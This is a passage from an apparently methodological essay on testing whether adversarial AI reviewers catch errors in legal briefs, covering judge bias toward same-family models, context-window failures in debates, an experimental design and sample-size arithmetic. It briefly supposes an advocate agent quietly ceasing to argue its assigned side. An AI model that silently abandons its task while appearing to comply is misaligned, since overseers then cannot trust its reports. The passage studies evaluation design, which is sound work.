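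The same work's headline result is a fall in the false guilty rate from 82.93% to 16.69%. The first figure belongs to the fine-tuned rival and the second to the full new system, so the difference doesn't measure the lawyer's effect. Even on the same Chinese cases, two comparisons give different estimates of that effect. Adding the lawyer to a plain version of the system cut the rate from 53.21% to 10.71%, or 42.5 points. Removing the lawyer from the full system raised it only to 27.86%, a difference of 17.2 points. The second estimate is the better guide because the rest of the system stayed the same.

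A grader from the same model family as the agents may share their errors. Goel and colleagues found that judges favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own. Ferreira and colleagues had several models grade biographies and found that the company behind the grader affected the scores more than the grader's size did. Using graders from several companies at least reveals any disagreement between them.

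A judge may also already know the answer, as models probably did with some of the famous Supreme Court cases. Asking the judge for a verdict before showing it any arguments shows how much it already knew.

Debates can also fail for a technical reason. Ferreira and colleagues found that long debates sometimes filled the model's context window, leaving no room for a final answer, and the scoring program counted the empty answers as wrong. Debate at first seemed to lose to voting by 1.84 points, but the gap shrank to 0.06 when the researchers reran the affected debates with more room.

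### A complete test

One experiment could separate the effects of the reviewer's role, its model and its evidence:

1. Lawyers collect 500 disputes with full files that never appeared online. For each, they list the facts and provisions that matter.
2. An agent writes one brief per dispute, half for claimants and half for respondents. The lawyers mark each brief that contains an error serious enough to change the outcome, such as the claim that Article 79 stops the buyer from ending the contract. The briefs then stay fixed.
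3. A reviewer reads every brief under each of the 12 combinations in the table below. It writes up to 300 words and then lists the serious errors it found, or "none".
4. A judge from a third company decides from the file and the brief alone, then again after reading the review.
5. Lawyers score the reviews without knowing which combination produced them.

| What varies | Options |
|---|---|
| Role | Neutral (check the brief), opposed (argue for the other party) or same side (argue for the same client) |
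| Model | The model that wrote the brief, or another company's model of similar accuracy |
| Evidence | The file plus the provisions that the first agent found, or the file plus the same number of provisions from the reviewer's own search |

The same-side reviewer shows how many errors a second advocate catches without opposing the first. If it catches as many as the opposed reviewer, opposition isn't the reason they are caught. The separate list of errors lets an opposed reviewer argue its case without pretending that the brief is wrong. The lawyers should also check that each advocate argued its assigned side, because opposition would look useless if the opponent stopped arguing its side without saying so.

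A fair test compares the adversarial setup with two simpler alternatives, each given the same token budget. In one, the first agent rechecks its own brief. In the other, three neutral reviewers each write a shorter report, and an error counts only if at least two of them list it.

The main results are three shares:

errors caught = wrong briefs in which the reviewer lists the real error ÷ all wrong briefs

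false alarms = sound briefs in which the reviewer lists an error ÷ all sound briefs

joint omissions = items missing from both the brief and the review ÷ all items on the lawyers' list

Suppose 100 of the 500 briefs are wrong. A neutral reviewer catches 40 errors and raises false alarms on 40 of the 400 sound briefs. An opposed reviewer catches 55 and raises 72 false alarms. Its d′ is 1.04, compared with 1.03 for the neutral reviewer, so it objects more readily but is no better at telling wrong briefs from sound ones. A firm worried about missed errors might still prefer it, though it could probably get the same result by telling the neutral reviewer to report weaker suspicions.

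Joint omissions, like the overlap between lists of provisions, should be compared with the rate expected by chance, and every reviewer should cite the same number of provisions.

The judge's verdicts need separate scoring. Comparing the judge's two decisions shows how often it ignores a real error that the reviewer found.

### How many cases it takes

Five hundred disputes sound like plenty, but with an error rate of 20% they contain only 100 errors. If a reviewer catches 40% of them, the standard error is about 5 points:

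√(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.049

The true catch rate could easily be anywhere from 30% to 50%. If two reviewers are tested on separate sets of 100 errors, the standard error of the difference between their catch rates is about 7 points, so the test couldn't reliably distinguish a 5-point gain from chance.

Giving both reviewers the same briefs helps, because errors that both catch or both miss no longer add noise. Elasky and colleagues also compared their setups on the same questions. Suppose 12.5% of the errors are caught only by the opposed reviewer and 7.5% only by the neutral one. With 100 errors, the standard error of the 5-point difference is about 4.4 points, so even this test could reliably detect only a gain of about 12 points or more.

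Detecting the 5-point gain with 80% probability would take about 620 errors, or 3,100 disputes. If each reviewer read separate briefs, it would take about 1,530 errors, or 7,650 disputes, per reviewer. False alarms are easier to measure because most briefs are sound. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the standard error over 400 sound briefs is only 1.5 points. A test with 500 disputes could therefore show clearly that an opponent raises more false alarms, but be too small to show whether it catches more errors.

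Running each reviewer several times reduces the effect of random variation in its wording, but 100 errors may still not represent every kind of error found in briefs. Planting errors would take less work than finding real ones, though a reviewer might learn to recognise planted errors. A reasonable compromise is to draft briefs for several thousand past disputes whose outcomes are known but unpublished. A program can then select the briefs that predict the wrong outcome, and lawyers can read these along with a random sample of the rest.
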